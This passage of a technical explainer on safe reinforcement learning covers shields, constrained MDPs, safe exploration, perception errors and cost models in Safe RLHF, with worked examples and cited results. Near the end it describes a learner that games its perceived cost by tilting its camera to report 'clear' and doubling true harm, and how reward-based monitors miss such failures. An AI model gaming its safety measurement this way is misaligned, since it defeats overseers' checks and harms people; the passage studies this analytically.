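Papers disagree somewhat about whether a shielded learner still converges. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield and the environment together form another MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges with a shield. The learner must in general see the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open, and the shield's rule for replacing actions must stay fixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) claims that shields which reject actions lack convergence guarantees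 in deep reinforcement learning. It proposes a differentiable shield that adjusts the policy's action probabilities instead. The two positions are partly compatible, because the first argument shows only that shielding preserves a guarantee the learning algorithm already has, and algorithms that use neural networks often have none.

In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four test domains. A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing without changing the score. The shield read the true depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

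### Shields that accept some risk

Sometimes no action is entirely safe. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of hitting a building, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would block every move. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore put the probabilities back into the model and compute how dangerous each action is.

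The calculation looks h steps ahead. Let vₕ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from s, over all policies. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. For every other state,

v₀(s) = 0

vₕ(s) = minimum over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) vₕ₋₁(s′)

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) vₕ(s′)

where the sums run over the next states s′. The risk of an action is thus the lowest that the agent can still achieve after taking it, if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A finite lookahead is necessary because over an unlimited time the probability of an accident is often 1 for every action. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in the model accumulate over longer horizons.

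Their shield compares each action with the safest one available. It allows a in state s if

f × risk(s, a) ≤ minimum over a′ of risk(s, a′)

where f is a strictness factor between 0 and 1. At f = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at f = 0.5 the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never without a move.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield with a lookahead of ten steps on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although its average score rose from −129 to 340 with the shield. Ten steps of lookahead were too few to keep the ghosts from encircling the player.

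### Why a relative threshold gives no overall guarantee

A relative shield allows the safest action in a state even when that action is very dangerous. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason such shields cannot bound the overall risk.

Small excesses in risk also add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, it fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The lowest achievable risk of failing from any stage onward is therefore 0.1. Taking the risky action at either of the first two stages raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which a relative shield with f = 0.5 allows. An agent that takes both risky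 actions fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The shield allows both because it calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards.

The relative shield prevents the ledge robot from using any of its permitted risk. The safest action near a ledge has a risk of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so for any f above 0 the shield blocks every action with a positive risk. The robot must therefore slow down at every ledge, as under the absolute rule.

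### An absolute threshold and its bound

Scarbro and colleagues use the same limit p in every state and allow an action only if risk(s, a) ≤ p. They prove that, whatever allowed actions the agent chooses,

Pr(unsafe within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that the start is safe and the agent never meets a stuck state, in which the shield allows nothing. The bound is easy to see. The risk of an allowed action includes the chance of landing in an unsafe state at the very next step, so that chance is at most p. The agent therefore gets through each step with probability at least 1 − p, and through n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. The lookahead h does not appear in the bound, because in the worst case the whole permitted risk falls on the next step. A longer lookahead may still make a particular system safer.

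The bound grows quickly with the number of steps. For p = 0.01 and n = 100,

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A shield that limits the risk to 1% at each decision may therefore let 63% of 100-step runs end in failure. To keep the risk over a whole run to 1%, the designer has to set p to about 0.0001. The ledge robot that tosses a coin at each ledge has the same 63% chance of causing some harm in 100 steps.

With p = 0.01, the shield forbids the ledge robot to drive fast near a ledge because the risk of doing so is 0.1, and the robot's chance of harm is then zero. With p = 0.1, the shield allows the robot to drive fast everywhere, and 87% of 100-step runs include harm. No threshold on single actions lets the robot earn the 1.9 that the budget permits. The shields of Heck and colleagues instead check the policy's action probabilities. At p = 0.01, such a shield could let the robot earn 1.82, the same as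 under the per-step limit on harm.

A moderate threshold can still help learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in which a drone had to deliver a package among buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of zero. The zero threshold forced it to fly around the buildings, while the other two let it pass between them, slightly farther from the walls.

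### Stuck states

A shield built from a game with absolute safety has no stuck states (states where it blocks every action) within the winning region. A shield with a risk threshold can have them even when the agent knows its state perfectly, because an action's risk is an average over its possible outcomes. Suppose the threshold p is 0.01, and an action has a 0.99 probability of leading to a harmless state and a 0.01 probability of leading to a state where every action has a risk of 0.5. The action's risk is about 0.005, so the shield allows it, even though it may lead to a stuck state.

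A short lookahead can also lead the agent into a stuck state. If a one-way corridor is longer than the lookahead and ends in a drop, entering it looks harmless, but once the drop comes within range, every action exceeds the threshold. Scarbro and colleagues note that changing p or the lookahead can make stuck states more or less likely in a given system.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous operation or handing control to a person when the agent gets stuck, and they regard a stuck state as an early warning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a fixed fallback such as braking or landing, or else the safest available action. Taking the safest action may exceed p at that step, so the n-step bound no longer covers the agent.

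### Limiting the risk of a whole run

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues against shields that track the risks an agent has already taken and become stricter as those risks accumulate. It argues that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already survived. However, a shield that ignores past risks lets the agent take the same permitted risk again at every step.

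Heck and colleagues show that for every limit on the failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield, even one with perfect memory, can both enforce the limit and leave all acceptable policies unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to the left or the right room, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one that always causes failure, and the designer accepts a total failure probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two rooms is within the limit. The shield observes only one room in any run, so it cannot distinguish these policies from one that takes the fatal action in both rooms. To leave the acceptable policies unchanged, it must allow the fatal action in both rooms, and it then also allows the policy that always fails.

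A shield can still keep risk within the limit if the risks it allows are fixed in advance. For example, it might allow the fatal action only in the left room. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what the agent tried to do. They start by allowing only the safest actions. For each recorded history and proposed choice, they check whether even the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would stay within the limit. If it would, they add the choice. The procedure can run while the agent is in use, but only between episodes, because a shield that changed during an episode could allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent happened to enter.

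They compared this online shield with a shield for absolute safety and with one that allows a fixed amount more risk than the safest action. The table shows the results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Each shield's cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task | No shield | Absolute safety | Fixed excess over the safest action | Online shield with memory |
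|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% |
| Drone delivery, smaller grid | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Drone delivery, larger grid | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The fixed excess had no effect in two of the tasks. In the third, it allowed more choices than the online shield and led to fewer failures. A designer who uses it therefore has to check the result for each task and each agent. The online shield stayed within the limit in all three tasks, as its proof guarantees, and still handled at least 700 decisions per second.

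### Shields and budgets compared

| | Shield | Constrained MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A model of how actions lead to unsafe states | A budget and a way to measure cost, plus the dynamics for an exact solution |
| What it limits | Each action, or the risk of each action | Expected total cost |
| When the limit applies | From the first step of learning | At the solution, and only approximately during learning |
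| Effect of a wrong model | The guarantee fails | None, if the learner uses measured costs and no model |
| Ledge robot | Reward 1.8, harm 0 | Reward 1.9, harm 0.01 |

The model takes more work than any other part of the shield, and methods for unknown dynamics try to reduce that work. But the model only has to cover what affects safety. In one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues could ignore which dots the player had eaten, which cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from games in small mazes, so their risk figures are only as accurate as those estimates.

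Primal-dual learning and shielding both use the perceived state to decide which action to take or allow, so either can go wrong if that state is wrong. A primal-dual learner with an accurate cost record raises its multiplier when harm exceeds the budget, whatever the cause. A fixed shield keeps allowing the same actions in the same perceived state, however often they have led to harm.

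## How can an agent stay safe while it is still learning how the world behaves?

A shield can block dangerous actions from the first step only because its designer already has a model of what those actions do. Suppose the ledge robot reads its surroundings correctly but does not know how often driving fast near a ledge causes harm, and tries it to find out. If the harm rate were 5%, the robot would get through n trials without harm with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The robot therefore needs 59 harmless trials in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The true rate is 10%, so 59 trials would cause about six harms, as many as the budget allows in 590 steps. Rarer harms take more trials to rule out, and the robot needs 2,995 harmless ones to be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.1%. Those trials would cover only one action in one kind of place.

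Every method of safe exploration therefore relies on prior knowledge, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Growing a known safe region

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) let an agent explore outward from a region the designer knows to be safe. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. Every state has a safety value that must stay above a limit, and the agent can measure this value, with some noise, only where it stands. The method assumes that the safety value is smooth, changing by at most L (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby states tend to have similar values, turns the measurements into a confidence interval for every state's safety value.

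For example, let the limit be 0 and L be 1 per metre. If the value at the robot's position lies between 3 and 5, every place within 3 metres must be safe. If another measurement narrows the interval to between 4 and 4.5, the radius grows to 4 metres. One round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Mark as safe every state close enough to the current region that its value cannot be below the limit.
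2. Keep only the states that the agent can reach, and from which it can return, by way of safe states.
3. Find the states where a favourable measurement would certify new ones, and pick the one with the widest confidence interval.
4. Go there by the shortest safe path, take a measurement and update the intervals.

The algorithm stops when no such state is left or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen tolerance. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds every state that any method could safely reach, up to that tolerance. The agent cannot reach a safe area on the far side of an unsafe strip. Step 2 keeps Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can always return, but avoids solving a large linear programme at every step.

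Yang and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the agent knows which states are forbidden but not exactly where its actions lead. For each state and action, the agent keeps a set of possible next states. An action belongs to the safe zone only if every possible next state is permitted and has an action in the zone. The agent computes the largest such zone, tries every action in it and records the results. For actions outside the zone, it then uses smoothness to rule out possible next states that do not fit the recorded transitions.

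A more accurate model allows a larger zone, which in turn supplies data to improve the model. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it rule out some possible way the world could behave outside it, so some assumption of continuity is necessary. The process ends at an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve, and the final zone may be smaller than the one a perfect model would give.

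In tests on a double integrator (a point on a line, controlled through its acceleration), a pendulum, and a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, the agent never entered a forbidden state. The share of the largest possible zone it found varied widely.

| Task | Lipschitz constant assumed | Rounds | Share of zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
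| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Double integrator | 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | 10 | 96% |

With an overestimate of 16%, the agent found about 1% of the zone. An underestimate is worse, because the agent may delete the true next state and lose the safety guarantee. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high value and lowering it gradually, but never below the true value, which the designer of a real system seldom knows. The agent's starting knowledge mattered just as much. When the agent knew the double integrator's exact dynamics within one grid step of its resting point, it found 0.4% of the zone, and when it knew them within two steps, it found all of it. Exact deletion is NP-hard, so the experiments used an approximation that leaves some impossible transitions in the model, which may explain some of the pendulum's shortfall.

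### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent with a harm budget may take some risks while it learns. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the usual scheme, optimistic-pessimistic exploration. The agent assumes the highest plausible reward and the highest plausible harm, then picks the best policy that still meets the budget. It tries actions it knows little about because their reward might be high, but limits how often it does so because their harm might be high too.

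The plausible range comes from counting. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses the standard estimate

T̂(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that led to s′. It averages the recorded rewards and costs in the same way. The more often the agent has tried an action, the narrower the range around the estimate.

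Under the pessimistic half, the ledge robot may drive fast at a share x of ledges as long as 0.2 × x × U ≤ 0.01, where U is the highest plausible harm rate near a ledge. The table uses 95% upper confidence limits for U and typical numbers of harms.

| Fast trials near ledges | Harms | Highest plausible harm rate | Share of ledges where it may drive fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 59 | 6 | 0.19 | 26% |
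| 1,000 | 100 | 0.12 | 43% |
| Rate known exactly | – | 0.10 | 50% |

At first the robot is allowed to drive fast near a ledge on only one step in a hundred, so at that pace the 59 trials take about 5,900 steps. They still cause about six harms, but the budget for that many steps allows 59. Pessimism keeps the harm within the budget by spreading the trials out.

This calculation relies on the robot knowing that driving slowly is harmless. If it had to assume a harm rate of 1 for slow driving as well, no policy would meet the budget and it could not start. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* points out that the pessimistic constraint may have no solution early in learning. One remedy is to mix in a policy that the designer knows to be safe. If that policy costs c₀, the budget is d and the untested policy could cost as much as u, the agent can follow the untested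 policy with probability

(d − c₀) / (u − c₀)

and still meet the budget on average. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses such a mixture to prove that no episode exceeds the expected budget, provided its confidence bounds hold. For the ledge robot, with c₀ = 0, d = 0.01 and u = 1 per step, the probability is 1%. Once the robot can show that the untested policy causes at most 0.05 harms per step, it rises to 20%.

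Theorists judge these algorithms by two running totals. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy within the budget, and violation is the cost in excess of the budget. A sublinear total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode tends to zero. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves sublinear bounds on both for an agent that does not know the budget and uses an optimistic estimate of it. The paper recommends optimistic estimates for tasks where some risk is acceptable in exchange for faster learning. A sublinear bound can still allow a lot of harm. If the total violation grows as the square root of the number of episodes, then after 10,000 episodes the average excess is only 0.01 but the total is 100.

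### Cautious policies and plausible models

Counting works only when the agent returns to the same state many times, which a robot with continuous positions and speeds never does. Wendl and colleagues instead start from a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on existing data, that meets the budget in every model of the dynamics they consider plausible. The agent follows its own policy and checks each proposed action before taking it. At step t it may take action a in state s only if

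C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where C is the discounted cost so far in the episode and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a and then following the cautious policy. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. To make Q pessimistic, Wendl and colleagues add a charge to the cost of each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty there, which avoids a search for the worst plausible model.

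For the ledge robot, the cautious policy is to drive slowly and the discounted budget is d = 1. Before it has any data, the robot must assume that one fast step near a ledge is certain to cause harm, so Q = 1. If it drives fast near a ledge at step 10 and causes harm, it has used 0.904 of the budget. It may not drive fast near a ledge again until step 234, when a further harm would count for less than the remaining 0.096. As the robot gathers data, Q falls towards 0.1 and the rule interferes less.

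Under this rule, every episode meets the expected budget with high probability. Wendl and colleagues also prove that regret grows sublinearly. Many earlier methods first explored without regard to reward, so their guarantees covered only the final policy. Both proofs assume known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on how complex the dynamics can be, and a cautious policy that is safe.

Vignola and colleagues, who test each policy on several plausible models of the dynamics, draw those models at random and reduce the budget slightly. A policy that meets the reduced budget in all of them is safe in reality if at least one is close enough to the truth. If a random model is close with probability w, the number needed for confidence 1 − δ is

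M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − w)

With w = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives 59 models, by the same arithmetic as the 59 trials, but here the failures happen inside a computer. In realistic problems w can be tiny, which makes the bound very large, though Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models were enough in practice. Their agent must also choose policies that visit sufficiently uncertain situations, and it stops exploring when no safe policy visits any. The final policy is nearly the best of those the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones.

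Both groups ran simulations and then trained a remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind tyres.

| | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | Five tasks in which the cautious policy had learned on altered dynamics | Swinging up a pendulum, and a pole on a cart |
| Result in simulation | Within the cost limit throughout, in all five | Within the cost limit throughout, in both |
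| Race car | Five training runs; about twice the cautious policy's reward, within the limit throughout | Three training runs; more reward than the starting policy, within the limit throughout |

Vignola and colleagues also trained agents that applied the cost limit only to the average model. These agents exceeded the limit in both simulated tasks and incurred higher costs on the car. A policy that looks safe under the average model can therefore be unsafe under another, equally plausible model.

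The car experiments used neural networks, which the proofs of Vignola and colleagues do not cover, and a motion-capture system that tracked the car from outside. Wendl and colleagues also trained an agent on small greyscale images of the cart and pole, and it stayed within its limit. This result is encouraging, but their theorem does not cover it because the theorem assumes that the agent observes the state.

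### A shield with learned probabilities

The probabilistic shields of the previous section need exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each unknown probability with an interval estimated from samples. The designer sets p, the highest acceptable probability of ever breaking the safety rule, and the shield works as follows:

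1. Sample each action in each state many times, and turn the counts into Clopper–Pearson intervals. Such an interval contains the true probability with at least a chosen confidence, however few the samples.
2. For each state, compute the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee if an adversary picks the least favourable probabilities within the intervals:

 w(s) = minimum over a of maximum over T of Σ T(s, a, s′) w(s′)

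 with w(s) = 1 if the rule is already broken.
3. Give the agent a violation budget y, which starts at p. At each step the agent proposes an action, or a probability for each action, and assigns a new budget to every possible next state s′, none lower than w(s′).
4. Allow the proposal only if the average of the new budgets, under the least favourable probabilities, is at most y. The budget assigned to the state that the agent actually reaches becomes the new y.

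The shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows keeps the probability of a violation at or below p. The budget starts at p, its average across runs never rises, and it equals 1 in every run that has broken the rule, so at most a share p of runs can break it. The budget is also always at least w(s), so the shield always allows the agent's safest action and the agent never gets stuck.

The shield is also the least restrictive one possible. If a policy is safe for all probabilities within the intervals, its proposals pass the check as long as they assign to each next state the policy's worst-case probability of a violation from that state on. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this for an exactly computed w, and bound the loss of reward when w is approximate.

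This is compatible with the coin-toss example of Heck and colleagues, where each of two rooms has a fatal action and no shield could enforce the limit of 0.5 without ruling out some acceptable policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid that problem by making the agent divide its budget between the rooms before the toss. It can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both. Because the agent has also committed itself for the room it does not enter, the shield can distinguish the acceptable policies from the one that always fails.

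Uncertainty about the coin makes the shield stricter. After 100 tosses, 50 of them to the left, the 95% interval for the probability of "left" runs from 0.40 to 0.60. If the agent assigns no budget to the right room, it may take the fatal action in the left room with probability at most 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. After 10,000 evenly split tosses, this limit rises to 0.98.

No number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. Fifty-nine harmless trials are compatible with a harm rate of almost 5%. The designer therefore has to list the possible transitions in advance, or state a minimum probability for any transition that can happen.

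Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. One shield used the true probabilities, one used the estimated probabilities as if they were exact, and two were robust shields, one with a list of possible transitions and one with only a minimum probability. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, set the overall confidence to 95%, and averaged the results over three training runs.

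Both robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. With few samples, they were cautious and earned less reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the intervals were too wide to build any shield. With more samples, their reward approached that of the shield with perfect knowledge. The shield that treated estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even if none had a violation, that would show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below 18%, so the main evidence for the robust shield's safety is its proof.

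The samples came from a simulator of the task itself, so collecting them harmed nobody. A robot that has to collect them in the real world risks causing harm during its trials.

### Misread states in the training data

All these methods require knowing which state the agent was in when it collected each piece of data. Turchetta and colleagues allow noise in the measured safety value, but not in the position where the agent measured it. The guarantees of Yang, Wendl, Vignola and their colleagues hold only if the true dynamics lie within the range of plausible models, and the robust shield is sound only if the true probabilities lie within its intervals.

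Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, argue that existing methods need someone to say which states are safe, and they use a simulator instead. Their check accepts an action if a planner can find a way back from the resulting state to the previous one, on the assumption that an agent can never leave an unsafe state. In 300,000 simulated runs among 15 obstacles, the check never accepted an unsafe state, although at its stricter setting it disagreed with the true safety labels 264,064 times. The method removes the need for labels, but the simulation still has to start from the agent's true state.

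Suppose the ledge robot learns the harm rate near ledges using its own camera. A good bump sensor counts the harms correctly, but the robot labels each step by what the camera reports. Only 80% of the steps reported as "ledge" are really near one, so the robot estimates a harm rate of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 instead of 0.10.

| Fast trials filed under "ledge" | Expected harms | 95% interval for the harm rate | Contains the true rate of 0.10? |
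|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.035 to 0.152 | yes |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.064 to 0.099 | no |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.075 to 0.085 | no |

When perception errors cause trials to be recorded under the wrong state, more data can narrow the robot's confidence interval around the wrong value. Suppose a shield allows driving fast near ledges once the whole 95% confidence interval for the risk lies below 0.09. It correctly blocks the action after 100 and 1,000 trials, but wrongly allows it after 10,000. The 95% confidence level accounts only for random sampling variation, not for the misrecorded trials.

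Yang and colleagues note that an agent with a wrong model can still be safe if the model errs on the side of caution. Here, false alarms lower the recorded harm rate near ledges, so the model underestimates the danger there. Missed ledges add harms to the steps reported as "clear", so the robot records a harm rate of 0.005 for those steps instead of zero. If no harm were ever allowed, the robot would then have to drive slowly everywhere, and its reward would fall from 1.8 to 1.0.

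The harm rate of 0.08 after a "ledge" report is correct for the terrain where the robot learned it, but the rate changes with how common ledges are. On terrain where half of all steps are near a ledge, 94% of the same camera's "ledge" reports are correct, and driving fast after one causes harm at a rate of 0.094. That rate is above the shield's limit and well outside the interval from 10,000 trials. More trials on the old terrain would only move the interval's upper end further from 0.094.

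## What goes wrong when a perception output is treated as the true state?

Suppose the ledge robot has learned its surroundings correctly and has the best policy for its budget, which is to drive fast on clear ground and toss a coin at each ledge. An engineer then connects the camera, and the robot applies this policy to the camera's reports as if they were the true state.

At the 20% of ledges that the camera misses, the robot always drives fast. At the other 80% it tosses its coin. Its chance of driving fast at a ledge is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.5, and its expected harm per step is

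0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.012

which is 20% over budget. Its reward does not change. The camera reports "clear" on 80% of steps and "ledge" on 20%, so the robot still drives fast on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 of all steps and earns 1.9. An engineer who computes the harm from the camera's reports counts 0.1 harms for each fast step after a "ledge" report and none for the rest. That gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.010, exactly the budget.

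The shield meant to allow no harm fails in a similar way. It blocks fast driving after a "ledge" report and allows it after a "clear" one, so it lets through an average of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 harms per step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33%.

| Robot | Reward per step | Harm computed from reports | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, perfect perception | 1.9 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
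| Budget, camera | 1.9 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Shield, perfect perception | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, camera | 1.8 | 0 | 0.004 |

The figures agree this closely because the camera happens to report as many ledges as there are. A camera with no false alarms would report a ledge on only 16% of steps. The robot with the budget would then earn 1.92, and its computed harm would fall to 0.008. Its true harm would stay at 0.012 because true harm depends only on the missed ledges.

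The shielded robot breaks its own rule, but its true harm of 0.004 would still be within the other robot's budget. It slows down after every "ledge" report, which leaves enough margin for the camera's errors.

### Harm recorded independently of perception

Whether a learner can detect such a breach depends on where its cost record comes from. If the record is independent of the camera, as with a bump sensor or a simulator that has access to the true state, a primal-dual learner measures 0.012 harms per step and raises λ until the robot slows down after more of the "ledge" reports. If the cost is computed from the perceived state, the learner measures 0.010 harms per step, which exactly meets its budget, and leaves λ at 10.

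Even with a perfect bump sensor, an engineer needs about 16,000 steps to have an 80% chance of detecting that the harm rate is 0.012 per step rather than the permitted 0.010, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. In that time the robot causes about 190 harms instead of the permitted 160. With the zero-harm shield, a single recorded harm proves that something is wrong, and the first one comes after 250 steps on average.

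A learner that optimises against a perceived cost can also increase the true harm. Suppose the robot can tilt its camera upward, so that the camera always reports "clear". It can then drive fast everywhere for a reward of 2.0 and a computed harm of zero. This policy beats every other on both counts, but its true harm is 0.02, twice the budget.

More data does not fix this, just as it does not fix trials recorded under the wrong state. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), a paper on tuning systems under safety limits, distinguishes its problem from that of some earlier methods, which handle safety measurements with a known amount of random noise. That noise averages out over many measurements. The paper treats limits that contain estimated parts, so nobody ever observes their true value, and more data does not average out the errors in those estimates.

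### When the cost is a learned judgement

Language models have no bump sensor. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on harm, which makes the task a constrained MDP. The cost is the output of a second network, the cost model, which scores how harmful a response is.

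Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and separately rank pairs of responses by harmlessness and by helpfulness. From the safety labels and harmlessness rankings, the cost model learned to give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. They first required every response to score at most zero. Reinforcement learning can hardly guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Since scores can be negative, very harmless responses can offset harmful ones in this average.

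On held-out data, the cost models from the three training rounds were wrong about whether a response was safe 4%, 15% and 14% of the time. Dai and colleagues also had people label the language model's responses, which gives a check that doesn't depend on the cost model. By those labels, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% before training to 2.45% after the third round, so an imperfect cost model can evidently still guide training well. The human labels are also imperfect, as the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

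Later tests were less favourable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of two cost models, the original and the paper's own, with human experts' judgements of the Safe RLHF language model's responses to 1,000 prompts.

| Cost model | Responses it passed as safe | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
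| Pandit and colleagues' own | 786 | 714 | 72 |

At least 714 of the responses were safe, so the original cost model wrongly rejected at least 628. Its errors were mostly false alarms, which reduced helpfulness. Roughly 9% of the responses that each model passed were unsafe, and the newer model passed more unsafe responses in total.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to keywords. The original model gave an unsafe score to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because it mentioned picking a lock. They also blame training the model on rankings. When the cost model compares two harmless responses, it has to give the slightly less safe one a higher score, which can push that score above zero. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

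The team that reported these results has a rival method and used its own labelling rule, which counts any information that might help a wrongdoer as unsafe. Its prompts also differ from those of Dai and colleagues, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of accuracy figures.

One comparison in the same paper uses perceived cost to measure safety. On 120 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, Pandit and colleagues count 98 unsafe responses from the Safe RLHF model and 14 from theirs. They classified the responses with their own cost model, which they had also used to train their language model. When people compared the two models' responses to 1,172 prompts, they found the response from Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 455. This is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the sevenfold reduction in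 unsafe responses suggests.

Most successors of Safe RLHF change the limit or how it is enforced. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them, and its own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the constrained approach to models that process images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average limit with one that must hold with high confidence. It still measures harm with a trained cost model, so the confidence applies only to that model's scores, and a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless counts as safe at any confidence level.

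### Tempting policies

The ledge robot exceeded its budget as soon as its camera made errors, because its policy had no margin. Good solutions to constrained MDPs typically have no margin, as Liu and colleagues show using the idea of a tempting policy. A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the budget. For the ledge robot, driving fast everywhere is tempting, with a reward of 2.0 and a harm of 0.02.

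The existence of a tempting policy also means that the best policy uses its whole budget. An agent can improve on any policy that costs less than the budget by mixing it with a tempting one. It tosses a weighted coin at the start of each run to choose between the two, with the weight set so that the average cost is exactly the budget. This mixture gets more reward than the original policy. The ledge robot that tosses its coin once per run is a mixture of this kind. The agent must remember the toss for the whole run, which requires the slightly larger policy class mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues add that in most environments the best policy uses the whole budget even without this larger class.

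If perception errors lead an optimal agent to earn more reward than it would with perfect perception, the agent is in effect following a tempting policy and must be over budget. Unexpectedly high reward is therefore a warning sign. For example, if the camera missed every ledge and raised no false alarms, the ledge robot's reward would rise to 2.0 and its harm would double. But an agent can also go over budget without earning more, as the robot does with its actual camera, which leaves its reward unchanged.

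Engineers are more likely to look for a drop in performance than a drop in safety. Liu and colleagues note that speed or distance to the goal is easy to monitor, while a safety signal such as a collision often appears only after the damage has happened. A monitor that flags low reward may catch a camera that raises too many false alarms, because the robot then drives slowly too often, but it will not catch a camera that misses ledges.

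### Smoothness and the size of the error

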